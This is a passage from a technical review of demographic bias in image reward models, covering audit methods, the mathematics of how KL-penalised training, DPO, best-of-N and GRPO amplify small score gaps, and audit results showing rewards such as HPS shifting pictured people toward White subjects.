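Xu attributes the result on synthetic faces to how the generator renders different skin tones. But each comparison used edited versions of one picture, so differences between generated people can't fully explain it. The synthetic faces may have been too bright to begin with. The result didn't carry over to real faces, and all three collections in the table are synthetic. Hausladen and colleagues compared CausalFace with two collections of real photographs, and CLIP gave similar results on six summary measures. That supports using CausalFace with CLIP, but they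 didn't test reward models trained on preferences.

Editing within a picture also works for few attributes. Xu requires an edit that leaves the composition alone, can be reversed without leaving artifacts, and changes something that can be measured reliably on a continuous scale. Skin lightness meets these requirements, but widening a torso to test body width distorts the picture, and the scores followed the distortion rather than the width. Skin lightness is also only part of how people perceive race, so these results neither confirm nor refute findings from the matched sets.

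### Regression and average ranks

To summarise scores from matched sets, Abdel Magid and colleagues first rescale them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each dataset and reward model. For each prompt, they then fit

score = b0 + b1 · race + b2 · gender + b3 · (race × gender) + error.

In a simplified case with two races, race is 0 for white and 1 for Black, and gender is 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. If the mean scores are 0.4 for white men, 0.2 for white women, 0.0 for Black men and −0.6 for Black women, then the intercept b0 is 0.4, the race coefficient b1 is −0.4, the gender coefficient b2 is −0.2 and the interaction coefficient b3 is −0.4. Black women therefore score 0.4 lower than the separate race and gender coefficients would predict.

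With this coding, b2 is the gender gap among white people only. The gap is −0.6 among Black people and −0.4 on average across both races, so a reader who took b2 for the overall gender gap would underestimate it by half. Coding the groups as −0.5 and 0.5 would make b2 equal the average gap.

Fitting each prompt separately matters because opposite skews can cancel:

| Prompt | Woman's score minus man's score |
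|---|---|
| "a photo of a nurse" | +0.4 |
| "a photo of an engineer" | −0.4 |

The average gender gap in a reward model's scores can be zero even when a generator trained on them would learn to draw more women as nurses and more men as engineers, because opposite skews cancel in the average. Skews can also cancel across races. In tests by Cai and colleagues, PickScore slightly favored women on average, but it favored men in pictures of Indian people and favored women by a larger margin in pictures of Latino people.

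Dividing scores by their standard deviation makes reward models with different units comparable, but the size of a gap then depends on how varied the dataset is. A raw gap of 0.1 becomes 0.5 in a set of plain faces with a standard deviation of 0.2, but only 0.2 in a set of varied scenes with a standard deviation of 0.5. Abdel Magid and colleagues found weaker gender effects for occupations in SocialCounterfactuals than in CausalFace, and suggest that uniforms and settings partly suppress the influence of gender. Rescaling could produce the same pattern even if the raw gaps were equal, because the scenes in SocialCounterfactuals are more varied.

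They also rank the pictures within each matched set, with rank 1 for the highest score, and average each group's ranks over all the sets. In the example above, white people have an average rank of 1.5 and Black people 3.5. Average ranks show how consistently a reward model orders the groups. They don't show how large the score differences are, since the ranks would be the same even if the four scores lay within 0.001 of each other.

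### Gaps that training ignores

A score gap affects training only if it is between outputs for the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor GRPO's updates. An auditor who compares a picture scored against "a male doctor" with another scored against "a female doctor" may therefore find a gap that would not affect training.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, separate the two kinds of gap for text. They scored the same response under two prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a white or a Black person, or a man or a woman. The reward model, from the open Skywork family, gave higher scores under the white and male prompts, by about 0.24 on average, but that constant gap would not by itself affect GRPO.

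The gap also depended on which prompt the response was written for. Responses written for the white prompt scored 0.33 higher under that prompt than under the Black prompt, while responses written for the Black prompt scored only 0.15 higher under the white prompt. Half the difference between these two gaps, about 0.09, is a bonus for matching the response to the group in the prompt. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15. GRPO can reinforce this matching because it compares responses to the same prompt, and those that the reward model favors for the group score higher than the others.

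Subtracting a baseline can also hide a gap that affects training. Hausladen and colleagues found that CLIP matched neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person" more strongly to Asian women than to other groups, and less strongly to Black men. They subtracted this baseline to isolate associations with traits such as friendliness, which suits an audit of stereotypes. Suppose one face scores 0.26 for "a friendly person" and 0.24 for "a person", while another scores 0.23 and 0.20. The second face has the stronger association with friendliness after subtraction (0.03 against 0.02), but a generator trained to raise the score for "a friendly person" would still learn to draw the first. An audit of a reward therefore also needs the full score.

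### Measures of equal scoring

In *MJ-BENCH*, Chen and colleagues summarise how evenly a judge scores matched pictures with three measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of picture pairs whose scores differ by less than a chosen threshold. The Gini-based equality score (GES) is 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2n²μ).

Here, s is a score, n is the number of pictures and μ is the mean score. The normalised dispersion score (NDS) is 1 − σ/μ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. A GES or NDS of 1 means that every picture got the same score, whereas a pairwise accuracy of 1 means only that the scores in each pair differ by less than the threshold.

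If three matched pictures score 0.30, 0.28 and 0.22, the mean is about 0.267 and the Gini coefficient is 0.32 / 4.8, or about 0.067, so GES is 0.933. The standard deviation is about 0.034, so NDS is 0.873. The table shows how the measures change with the scores, using a threshold of 0.05 for pairwise accuracy.

| Scores | Pairwise accuracy | GES | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 | 1/3 | 0.933 | 0.873 |
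| The same scores plus 1 | 1/3 | 0.986 | 0.973 |
| The same scores times 10 | 0 | 0.933 | 0.873 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding 1 to every score makes a judge look much fairer on GES and NDS, even though its preferences haven't changed. Multiplying every score by 10 also preserves their order and doesn't affect GES or NDS, but it makes pairwise accuracy look worse. So none of the three measures can rank judges that use different scales. GES and NDS also break down when the mean score is zero or negative, which can happen with Bradley-Terry scores because their zero point is arbitrary. None of the three measures accounts for which group each picture belongs to, so they can't show which group a judge prefers.

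Auditors need to test competence alongside fairness, because a judge that gives every picture the same score would get a perfect result on all three measures while being useless as a judge. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the VLM with the highest pairwise accuracy on the bias test was close to chance at choosing the picture that fit the prompt.

### Linear probes of internal features

Before a reward model scores a picture, it turns the picture into a vector of internal features. A linear probe tests what information those features contain. The auditor collects vectors for pictures with known labels, such as perceived gender, fits a linear classifier to them, and tests it on new pictures. If the classifier does much better than chance, a weighted sum of the features is enough to predict the label. The boundaries that Liang and colleagues fitted work the same way, but they belong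 to an image generator, not a reward model.

A probe can detect gender in a reward model's features even if the score doesn't depend on gender. Imagine a reward model with two internal features, one for sharpness and one for gender. Its score could be 2 × sharpness, which ignores gender, or 2 × sharpness + 0.3 × gender, which depends on it. The probe would detect gender perfectly in both cases. A reward model may also need information about gender for a legitimate reason, such as checking whether a picture fits the prompt "a female doctor".

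To test whether the score uses a feature, an auditor can shift the vector in the direction the probe found and see whether the score changes. For a linear scorer such as the LAION aesthetics predictor, a simple formula gives the whole gap between two groups of pictures:

mean score gap = w · (mean vector for women − mean vector for men),

where w is the scorer's list of weights. Even then, the direction may partly track something that goes along with gender in the labelled pictures, such as long hair. A failed probe isn't proof of absence either, because a later layer of the network could still extract gender in a nonlinear way.

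### The generator's output, before and after

The most direct evidence of harm comes from comparing a generator's output before and after the reward steers it, because a skew in the final pictures alone could come entirely from the base model. Researchers have to keep everything else the same to isolate the reward's effect.

Abdel Magid and colleagues audit reward models with noise optimisation. They first search for starting noise that produces, for example, an image of a Black female doctor from a prompt that mentions only a doctor. They then optimise the noise for 100 steps to raise the reward, and compare the perceived race and gender at the start and end.

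That starting noise is unusual, and a generator that rarely draws Black women as doctors might drift back to its usual picture under any optimisation. Two controls help rule this out. One is a reward computed only from the picture's fine detail, without training data. The other reverses the reward model's score, so optimisation lowers it. If the same drift appeared with both controls, the reward model's preferences would be a poor explanation for it.

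Fine-tuning needs a similar comparison. The developers of the video generator T2V-Turbo-V1 had trained it with three scoring models at once, which made it unsuitable for isolating the effect of one reward, so Cai and colleagues fine-tuned one base model separately with each of three image reward models. This design can show that a reward model changed who appears, but an auditor also needs matched pictures to identify which property of its scores was responsible.

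Before-and-after comparisons also depend on the demographic labels given to the outputs. Abdel Magid and colleagues averaged CLIP's vectors for portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender, then gave each generated picture the label of the nearest average. Several of the reward models they tested are also built on CLIP, so optimisation could change a picture's CLIP vector, and therefore its label, more than it changes what a viewer sees. Cai and colleagues instead combined the votes of three VLMs over 16 frames per video. On 400 videos, the combined votes correlated with human labels at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity. Their bias measures hardly changed when they kept only the videos on which people and VLMs agreed.

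### Counting who appears

Once the pictures have labels, auditors summarise them in several ways. Suppose a generator draws 100 doctors, of whom 70 are men and 30 are women. Seventy are white, and 10 each are Black, East Asian and Latino. With P as a group's share and k as the number of groups, the usual measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Value here | If perfectly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender proportion score | (men − women) / total | 0.40 | 0 |
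| Deviation from an equal share | P − 1/k | +0.45 for white people, −0.15 for each other group | 0 |
| Simpson's diversity index | 1 − Σ P² | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | −Σ P ln P | 0.94 | 1.39 |

Simpson's index is the probability that two pictures drawn at random, with replacement, show people from different groups. Entropy is more sensitive to the loss of a small group. If training replaced the 10 Latino doctors with 5 more Black and 5 more East Asian doctors, Simpson's index would fall by only 3%, to 0.465, while entropy would fall by 13%, to 0.82. The deviation for white people wouldn't change. Neither index shows which group is dominant, so auditors should also report each group's share.

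An audit that measures how far each group's share deviates from an equal share has to keep the number of groups fixed. Cai and colleagues define the equal share as one seventh, so no deviation can be lower than about −0.14, yet they report values as low as −0.43. Their figures are consistent if the equal share was calculated only over the groups that appeared. After fine-tuning with HPSv2.1, only two groups remained, and the deviation for white people fell from 0.64 to 0.43. This looks like an improvement, but if the equal share was calculated that way, the white share rose from about 89% to 93%.

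### Choosing a yardstick

Every measure of skew needs a standard for comparison. Howard and colleagues use the desired share as theirs, defining skew as the logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its desired share. They apply it to image search, but it works equally well for generated pictures. Suppose women hold 88% of nursing jobs in the relevant country, and a base model draws 75 women among 100 nurses while the fine-tuned generator draws 88. The fine-tuned generator's skew is zero if the desired share is women's share of nursing jobs, but positive if it is the base model's share.

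| Yardstick | Expected number of women | Skew towards women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 0.57 |
| Employment statistics | 88 | 0 |
| The base model's output | 75 | 0.16 |

The same 100 pictures match the employment statistics exactly, but they are far from equal shares and more skewed than the base model's output. If the base model had drawn 95 women, comparing the two would show that fine-tuning had reduced the skew.

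Comparing the trained generator's output with the base model's is the right way to find out what the reward did, although a reward that leaves a badly skewed generator as it was can still pass this test. Comparing the output with equal shares for each demographic group shows whom a generator draws when the prompt gives no information about the person. Cai and colleagues use equal shares only as a diagnostic and don't claim that real groups are equally common in every activity.

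Employment statistics help test whether a reward model's scores reflect who currently does each job. Abdel Magid and colleagues compare the gender gap in scores for each occupation with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A match could count as realism or as a stereotype, depending on the use. It might suit a picture meant to illustrate today's US workforce, but a user in another country who asks for a picture of one nurse hasn't asked for a woman or for someone typical of US nurses.

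## How training turns a small score gap into a large change in who appears

Suppose a reward model scores pictures of group A 0.02 higher than equally good pictures of group B. Even a gap this small can have a large effect, depending on how the developer uses the score. In the examples below, the prompt mentions neither group, and the base model shows group A in 60% of pictures and group B in 40%.

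### The optimum of KL-penalised training

For a single prompt, let p0(x) be the probability that the base model draws picture x, and p(x) the probability after training. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty looks for the p that maximises

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p0(x)),

where the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. Setting the derivative for each picture to zero gives

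r(x) − β (log(p(x) / p0(x)) + 1) + λ = 0,

and solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this form a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it after it had appeared in control theory. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, use the same optimum for image generators.

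To get a group's new share, add up p(x) over all the pictures that show the group. Let M(A) be the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's pictures of group A, and M(B) the same for group B. Then

new odds of A to B = old odds × M(A) / M(B).

If quality varies the same way in both groups and A's scores are higher by a fixed gap, the last factor is exp(gap/β). The base model's odds are 60/40, or 1.5. With β at 0.1 and a gap of 0.02, the odds become 1.5 × exp(0.2) ≈ 1.83, so A's share rises to about 65%. With a gap of 0.2, they become 1.5 × exp(2) ≈ 11.1, and A's share rises to about 92%.

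| Score gap | A's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60% | 65% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so an auditor can learn little from a gap without knowing the β that a developer will use. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that the variety of outputs at the optimum depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how the rewards compare with the base model's probabilities. Training often stops before the optimum, so actual shifts can be smaller than those in the table.

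The same multiplier removes a larger fraction of a rare group's appearances, even though the drop in percentage points is smaller. If the base model shows B only 5% of the time, a gap of 0.2 at β = 0.1 cuts B's share to 0.7%. B loses about 4 percentage points, which is about 86% of its appearances. When B starts at 40%, it loses about 32 points, or about 79% of its appearances.

### When the reward is neutral

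If the scores of A and B follow the same distribution, M(A) equals M(B) and the odds stay at 1.5 for every value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same point for individual outputs: two outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities even when β is lowered, so the rarer one stays rarer. A base model that draws men for 95% of doctors will therefore still do so after training on a neutral reward. However, *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fairer reward leads to a fairer language model than an unconstrained reward does.

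A reward can favor one group even when both groups have the same average score, so an audit that compares only averages would miss the bias. Suppose A and B have the same average, but A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and B's have one of 0.08. If both follow a normal distribution, M(A)/M(B) = exp((0.10² − 0.08²) / 2β²). At β = 0.1, A's share rises from 60% to 64%, and at β = 0.05 it rises to 76%. A gains because it has more of the very high scores, which the exponential weights most heavily.

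A reward model that scores only quality can also change how often each group appears if the base model draws one group less well, as in the earlier example of women doctors.

### From preference pairs straight to the generator

DPO, which fits the generator to preference pairs, uses the same formula in reverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearrange it to express the reward through the generator's own probabilities:

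r(x) = β log(p(x) / p0(x)) + β log Z.

Both pictures in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, which cancels in the difference between their scores. That leaves a loss that a developer can compute without a reward model:

−log σ(β log(p(winner) / p0(winner)) − β log(p(loser) / p0(loser))).

If raters pick the A picture over an equally good B picture 55 times in 100, the score gap is about 0.2. The generator fits these choices best when β times the change in its log odds of producing A rather than B equals that gap. At β = 0.1, this raises A's share from 60% to 92%, the same result as training with a reward model that had learned the gap. Even if raters pick A only 51 times in 100, A's share rises from 60% to 69%. These figures assume many rated pairs and a generator flexible enough to fit them. A skew can therefore pass from raters to a generator without any reward model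 that an auditor could test.

The loss also doesn't correct for how far the base model already leans towards A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that KL-penalised training inherits the base model's leaning even if the reward represents human preferences perfectly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and the base model already shows A 60% of the time. At β = 1, training multiplies the raters' odds by the base model's, which raises A's share from 60% to 69%. Without the penalty, a reward that reflects a 51-to-49 preference would make the generator produce only the majority's choice.

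### Repeated rounds

Developers often train in several rounds, and the result depends on which model the KL penalty is measured against. If each round starts from the previous round's model and measures the penalty against it, each round multiplies A's odds by the same factor again. With a gap of 0.02 and β at 0.1, A's share reaches 65% after one round, 80% after five and 92% after ten. Ten such rounds have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.01. If every round measures the penalty against the original base model instead, the optimum stays at 65%.

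Some current methods for training image generators use a moving reference, a copy of the generator that they regularly update towards the latest version. Zhu and colleagues warn that if the reference follows the generator too closely, the generator can drift further and further, so they add a second KL penalty that ties the generator to the original model.

Users can produce the same effect without a reward model when they post their favourite of several pictures online and a later generator trains on the posted pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved that when users choose from very many pictures, t rounds of this loop are equivalent to KL-penalised training with β = 1/t.

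The researchers also tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and they kept 2,500, selecting them by how confidently a classifier recognised them. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew more and more uneven, even though the reward was not designed to favour any class. When the researchers mixed real photographs into each round, the shares stayed roughly even.

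Users' tastes may also change as they see more generated pictures. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their model, if training uses only curated pictures, whichever option had an early advantage eventually takes over. Adding enough reference data prevents this.

### Selecting the best of N

If all the pictures are equally good and the reward model always scores A higher, a user of best-of-N sees B only when all N pictures show B. If the pictures are independent, the probability of that is 0.4^N, so B's share falls from 40% to 2.6% at N = 4. The size of the gap doesn't matter here, because best-of-N picks the highest-scoring picture however small its lead.

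Random variation in quality softens the effect, since an excellent picture of B can beat a mediocre picture of A. To model this variation, the table uses a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail of high values. The probability that picture i wins is then exp(rᵢ/b) / Σ exp(rⱼ/b), where r is the picture's score before the random variation and b sets the size of that variation. Ferbach and colleagues use the same rule for human choices.

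| Score gap, in standard deviations of quality | B's share at N = 4 | At N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 26% |
| 1 | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 9% | 5% |
| Quality doesn't vary | 2.6% | practically 0% |

A score gap that is small compared with the variation in quality therefore does little harm, even with 64 candidates. If quality is normally distributed instead, B's share keeps falling slowly as N grows, because very high scores are rarer and a fixed score advantage matters more among them.

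Selection can also raise a rare group's share, but it can't make any picture more than N times as likely as before. If the base model shows B 5% of the time, a reward model that always scores B higher raises B's share to only 19% at N = 4.

### Standardised rewards in GRPO

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each batch, a tiny gap can have as much effect as a large one. Suppose a batch of eight has five pictures of A and three of B, all equally good. If each A picture scores g higher than each B picture, the batch mean is 5g/8 above B's score, and the standard deviation is g√15/8, or about 0.48g. Each A picture then gets a standardised reward of (3g/8) / 0.48g ≈ +0.77, and each B picture gets about −1.29. The g cancels, so a gap of 0.0001 gives the same values as a gap of 1.

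Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, so a score gap far below that constant has little effect. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) includes such a constant in its analysis and still finds that dividing by the standard deviation can greatly overstate how much better one picture is than another.

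Variation in quality reduces the effect here too, because it adds to the standard deviation. For a raw gap of 0.02 in the same batch, the average difference between the standardised rewards of A and B is roughly:

| Standard deviation of quality | Standardised gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that for large batches GRPO in effect maximises the reward divided by its standard deviation. With an ordinary KL penalty, this is like multiplying β by the standard deviation. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 and β is 0.1, a raw gap of 0.02 acts like one of 0.2, and A's share at the optimum is about 92% instead of 65%. The original GRPO penalty leads to a different formula, but that formula also multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that rises with the standardised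 reward.

Vojnovic and Yun note that in a batch of two pictures, the smallest possible, the standardised rewards are always +1 and −1. The higher-scoring picture therefore gets the same reward however small its lead. If quality follows a normal distribution and the gap is a fifth of its standard deviation, A scores higher than B about 56% of the time.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the result of training as well as its speed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division, rather than subtracting the mean, as the step that changes the objective. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that the division moved the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19 in a language-model test with a bonus for diverse answers.

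Image reward models are prone to this problem because they often give similar pictures nearly the same score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an "illusory advantage". They say it makes generators trained with HPSv2 drift towards oversaturated colours and also magnifies small biases in the reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and diversity of answers when rewards were noisy and closely spaced.

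Noise favours A in some batches and B in others, so much of it averages out, but a demographic gap pushes in the same direction every time. The push may also grow during training, because the generator's pictures vary less in quality as they become more alike. If the standard deviation of quality falls from 0.1 to 0.02 in the example above, the standardised gap rises from 0.20 to 0.90.

Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates. A picture's win rate is the share of the other pictures in the batch that it beats. This helps if a bias is too small to change the order of the pictures. But if the pictures are equally good and the judge consistently prefers A, the A pictures still win every comparison with the B pictures.

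### Other reasons a generator loses diversity

A generator may show fewer kinds of people after training even if the reward model has no demographic preference. When the KL penalty's weight β is small, the optimal generator produces mostly the few highest-scoring pictures, whoever they show. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure towards fewer outputs to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a model unable to represent the ideal distribution may end up producing only a handful of acceptable outputs.

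The training process can narrow the output further. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the KL penalty acts only on pictures the generator draws. If B's share has fallen to 5%, about two in three batches of eight contain no picture of B, and the penalty can't help restore B's share in those batches. When Liu and colleagues trained versions of Stable Diffusion with PickScore, the people and compositions in the pictures became more alike. This result alone doesn't show whether PickScore's preferences or training's general tendency to reduce variety narrowed who appeared.

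Comparing pictures across many prompts can help distinguish a loss of diversity from a shift in the overall share. Suppose the generator has collapsed until it draws only one picture for each of 100 prompts, and the base model shows A 60% of the time for every prompt. If the reward is neutral, about 60 of the pictures will show A. If the reward favors A by 0.2 and β is 0.1, typically more than 90 will. Diversity within each prompt is zero in both cases, but the overall share moves only in the second.

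Another test is to train the same generator with different reward models. A general loss of diversity should look much the same each time, whereas reward-driven changes should vary with each model's preferences. Cai and colleagues found that these preferences differ, with HPSv2.0 leaning strongly towards men and PickScore staying close to CLIP.

The most direct way to separate the causes is to remove demographic information from the reward and leave the rest of the training unchanged. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* does this with DPO and GRPO on two versions of Stable Diffusion. It uses a linear probe to find the directions in the reward model's features that encode perceived race and gender, and removes them before computing the score. This restored most of the race and gender entropy that the generators had lost in training, while preserving image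 quality and prompt fidelity. A general loss of diversity would have remained, so the result suggests that demographic bias in the reward caused most of the loss of demographic diversity in these experiments. As with any linear probe, the removed directions may partly have encoded traits correlated with race or gender.

A change in the guidance scale can also look like an effect of the reward. This setting controls how strongly an image generator follows the prompt. In the usual method, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and guidance exaggerates the difference between them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate this effect from the skew that a generator has at a fixed reference scale:

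total bias = (share at the chosen scale − share at the reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share).

They generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales, without training the models on any reward. In a version of FLUX.2, an occupation's highest and lowest shares of women across the five scales differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points. That is more than three times the effect of a score gap of 0.02 at β = 0.1 in the running example.

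The shift also favoured men. For occupations in which most US workers are men, raising the guidance scale increased the share of men in 96% of the tests on FLUX.2. For occupations in which most workers are women, it increased the share of women in only 40%. Kim and colleagues trace the difference to the model's prediction without a prompt, which leans towards women. Guidance subtracts that prediction and so pushes the picture towards men.

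Guidance is mathematically close to KL-penalised training. It multiplies the probability of each picture by f(x)^w, where f measures how well the picture fits the prompt and w is the scale, so log f corresponds to the reward and w to 1/β. Kim and colleagues prove that the target distribution keeps its group ratios at every scale if f has the same distribution in each group. As with a neutral reward, it would not be enough for f to have the same average in each group.

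A generator can even learn the effects of guidance. Zhu and colleagues explain that many recent training methods run the generator without guidance to save computation, and so keep it close to a guided version of the base model. With no reward, this training would still teach the generator to imitate guided pictures, including any skew that guidance adds. Comparing the trained generator with an unguided base model would then make that skew look like an effect of the reward.

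## Image reward models, whom they score higher and what optimisation does to the picture

Widely used image reward models do have score gaps like those assumed in these examples. Abdel Magid and colleagues presented the broadest audit of these models at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. They scored matched pictures of people from different groups, then used each reward model to steer three image generators and recorded how the people in the pictures changed.

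### Whom the scores favour

For the scoring experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues ran PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and plain CLIP on the three collections of matched pictures described earlier. Many prompts followed the pattern "a photo of a [word] person", using about 40 adjectives from psychological research on stereotypes. These adjectives concern warmth ("friendly"), competence ("skilled"), status ("wealthy", "powerless") or beliefs ("religious", "liberal"). Other prompts used loaded descriptions such as "exotic" and "thug", or named an occupation.

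The reward models HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, with White men above White women. White people ranked highest even for words such as "dishonest" and "emotional". This looks more like a general bonus for White faces than a learned association between White people and good qualities, which should have reversed the order for bad ones. A general bonus could affect any prompt that doesn't specify race.

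By contrast, VQAScore ranked White people highest for positive words. For negative words it ranked them much lower, and it scored pictures of Black people above pictures of White people. A generator trained on this score could learn to draw a White person for "honest" and a Black person for "dishonest" while its overall racial mix barely changed. Like VQAScore, ByteDance's rewards for Seedream 3.0 are the probability that a VLM answers "Yes". The VLMs differ, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to test such rewards with negative prompts as well as positive ones.

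CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last. The racial gaps of CLIP, PickScore and VQAScore were smaller than those of HPS and ImageReward.

On average across the reward models, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest score gaps between men and women named an occupation, as did 23.4 of the 30 with the largest interactions between race and gender. These counts are hard to judge without the size of each prompt set, because a random selection would also contain mostly occupations if most prompts named one. The direction of the gaps is more informative. The larger the share of women in an occupation, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the more the scores tended to favour the picture of a woman.

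### Whether matching the job market makes a score accurate

Someone could defend these scores as accurate. Suppose women hold 88% of nursing jobs, as in the earlier example, and 47.1% of all jobs, the audit's figure for the US workforce. A working woman is then about eight times as likely as a working man to be a nurse. A judge that has to guess from a man's face and a woman's face alone which person is a nurse should pick the woman.

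A reward model has a different task, which is to score how well a picture fits a prompt. A picture of a man in scrubs beside a hospital bed fits "a photo of a nurse" equally well however many other nurses are women. The gaps were weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and settings show the occupation, but they didn't disappear. The prompt also names no gender, so a user has no reason to expect the software to score pictures of either gender lower.

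Even if a reward model's scores matched the gender statistics for a job exactly, the pictures produced after training on it would not. Suppose the base model draws women for 88% of nurses, and the score gap between women and men equals the log of those odds. KL-penalised training at β = 1 then squares the odds, which raises the share of women to 98%. Optimising each picture separately could go further, because changing the man in any picture to a woman would raise its score.

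The scores don't match the statistics exactly either. Abdel Magid and colleagues found a substantial number of majority-female occupations for which the reward models scored men higher, but no such reversal for majority-male occupations. One way to picture this is to write the gap for an occupation as

woman's score − man's score = a + b × (share of women in the occupation − 47.1%).

The correlation with the job market means that b is positive. The one-sided errors suggest that a is negative, which amounts to a bonus for men in every occupation. If the judge only tracked the job market, a would be about zero. This bonus affects training because it raises the score of a picture of a man relative to a picture of a woman made for the same prompt.

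The correlation also doesn't show that the reward models learned from the job market. CLIP's gender associations follow the pictures and captions on the web, and those pictures could resemble the US workforce closely enough to produce the same pattern. The racial bias is even harder to defend as accurate, because no statistic could justify scoring White people higher for both "honest" and "dishonest".

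### How ReNO changes a picture

The audit uses ReNO (reward-based noise optimisation) to see what a reward does to a generator's output. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues introduced the method in *ReNO* (2024) for one-step generators, which turn noise into a finished picture in a single pass. Each round traces the score back through the reward model and the generator, then changes the starting noise slightly to raise the score, leaving the generator's weights alone. A regularisation term keeps the noise close to the kind the generator was trained on.

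The original method by Eyring and colleagues takes 10 to 50 rounds, or 20 to 50 seconds. They offered it as an alternative to fine-tuning, which can lead a generator to exploit flaws in the reward.

ReNO can rearrange an entire scene to increase a reward. MCML (2025), a research centre in Munich, illustrates it with prompts such as "An orange chair to the right of a black airplane" and a request for a motorcyclist drinking coffee, where the aim is to avoid showing the coffee as a passenger. A method that can move a chair or a cup in this way can also replace a person who already fitted the prompt.

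Abdel Magid and colleagues ran 100 rounds per picture, twice the top of the original range, so their pictures may have changed more than they would in ordinary use.

### How the audit found its starting pictures

An image generator given the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital" may almost never draw a Latino woman. Generating images at random until one appeared would take too long, so the team searched for noise that would produce one, using a procedure modelled on SeedSelect, a method for drawing rare concepts.

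They combined 15 occupations with four racial groups and two genders, for a total of 120 combinations. For each combination, the generator FLUX.1-dev drew three reference pictures from a full description, such as "photo of a Black female doctor working in a hospital". The team then adjusted the noise of a one-step generator until CLIP placed its picture close to the references and to matching words, and far from words such as the opposite gender. The prompt included the gender for the first 200 rounds and named only the occupation for the next 200. The team added the first stage because searches that began with only the occupation often failed to reach the intended group.

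Many searches still failed to produce a picture labelled as the intended group. Of the 1,800 starting pictures, 1,114 were labelled White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino. If the team divided its searches evenly, with 450 for each group, most of the searches for Asian and Latino people failed. A CLIP network assigned the labels, which complicates the results for rewards that are also built on CLIP.

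The team ran ReNO from each starting picture with a prompt that mentioned neither race nor gender. They compare this to a user who asks software to improve a picture and expects it to still show the same person.

### The shift towards White subjects

The table shows the share of pictures in each group labelled White after optimisation. In the last column, the team reversed the reward, so ReNO searched for a lower score. The bottom row is a control that uses no learned reward and depends only on fine detail.

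| Reward | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White | Average | Average with the reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 25.4% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 76.1% | 30.4% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 36.2% | 13.9% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% | 19.9% | 27.4% |
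| Fine-detail control | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% | 19.6% | 10.5% |

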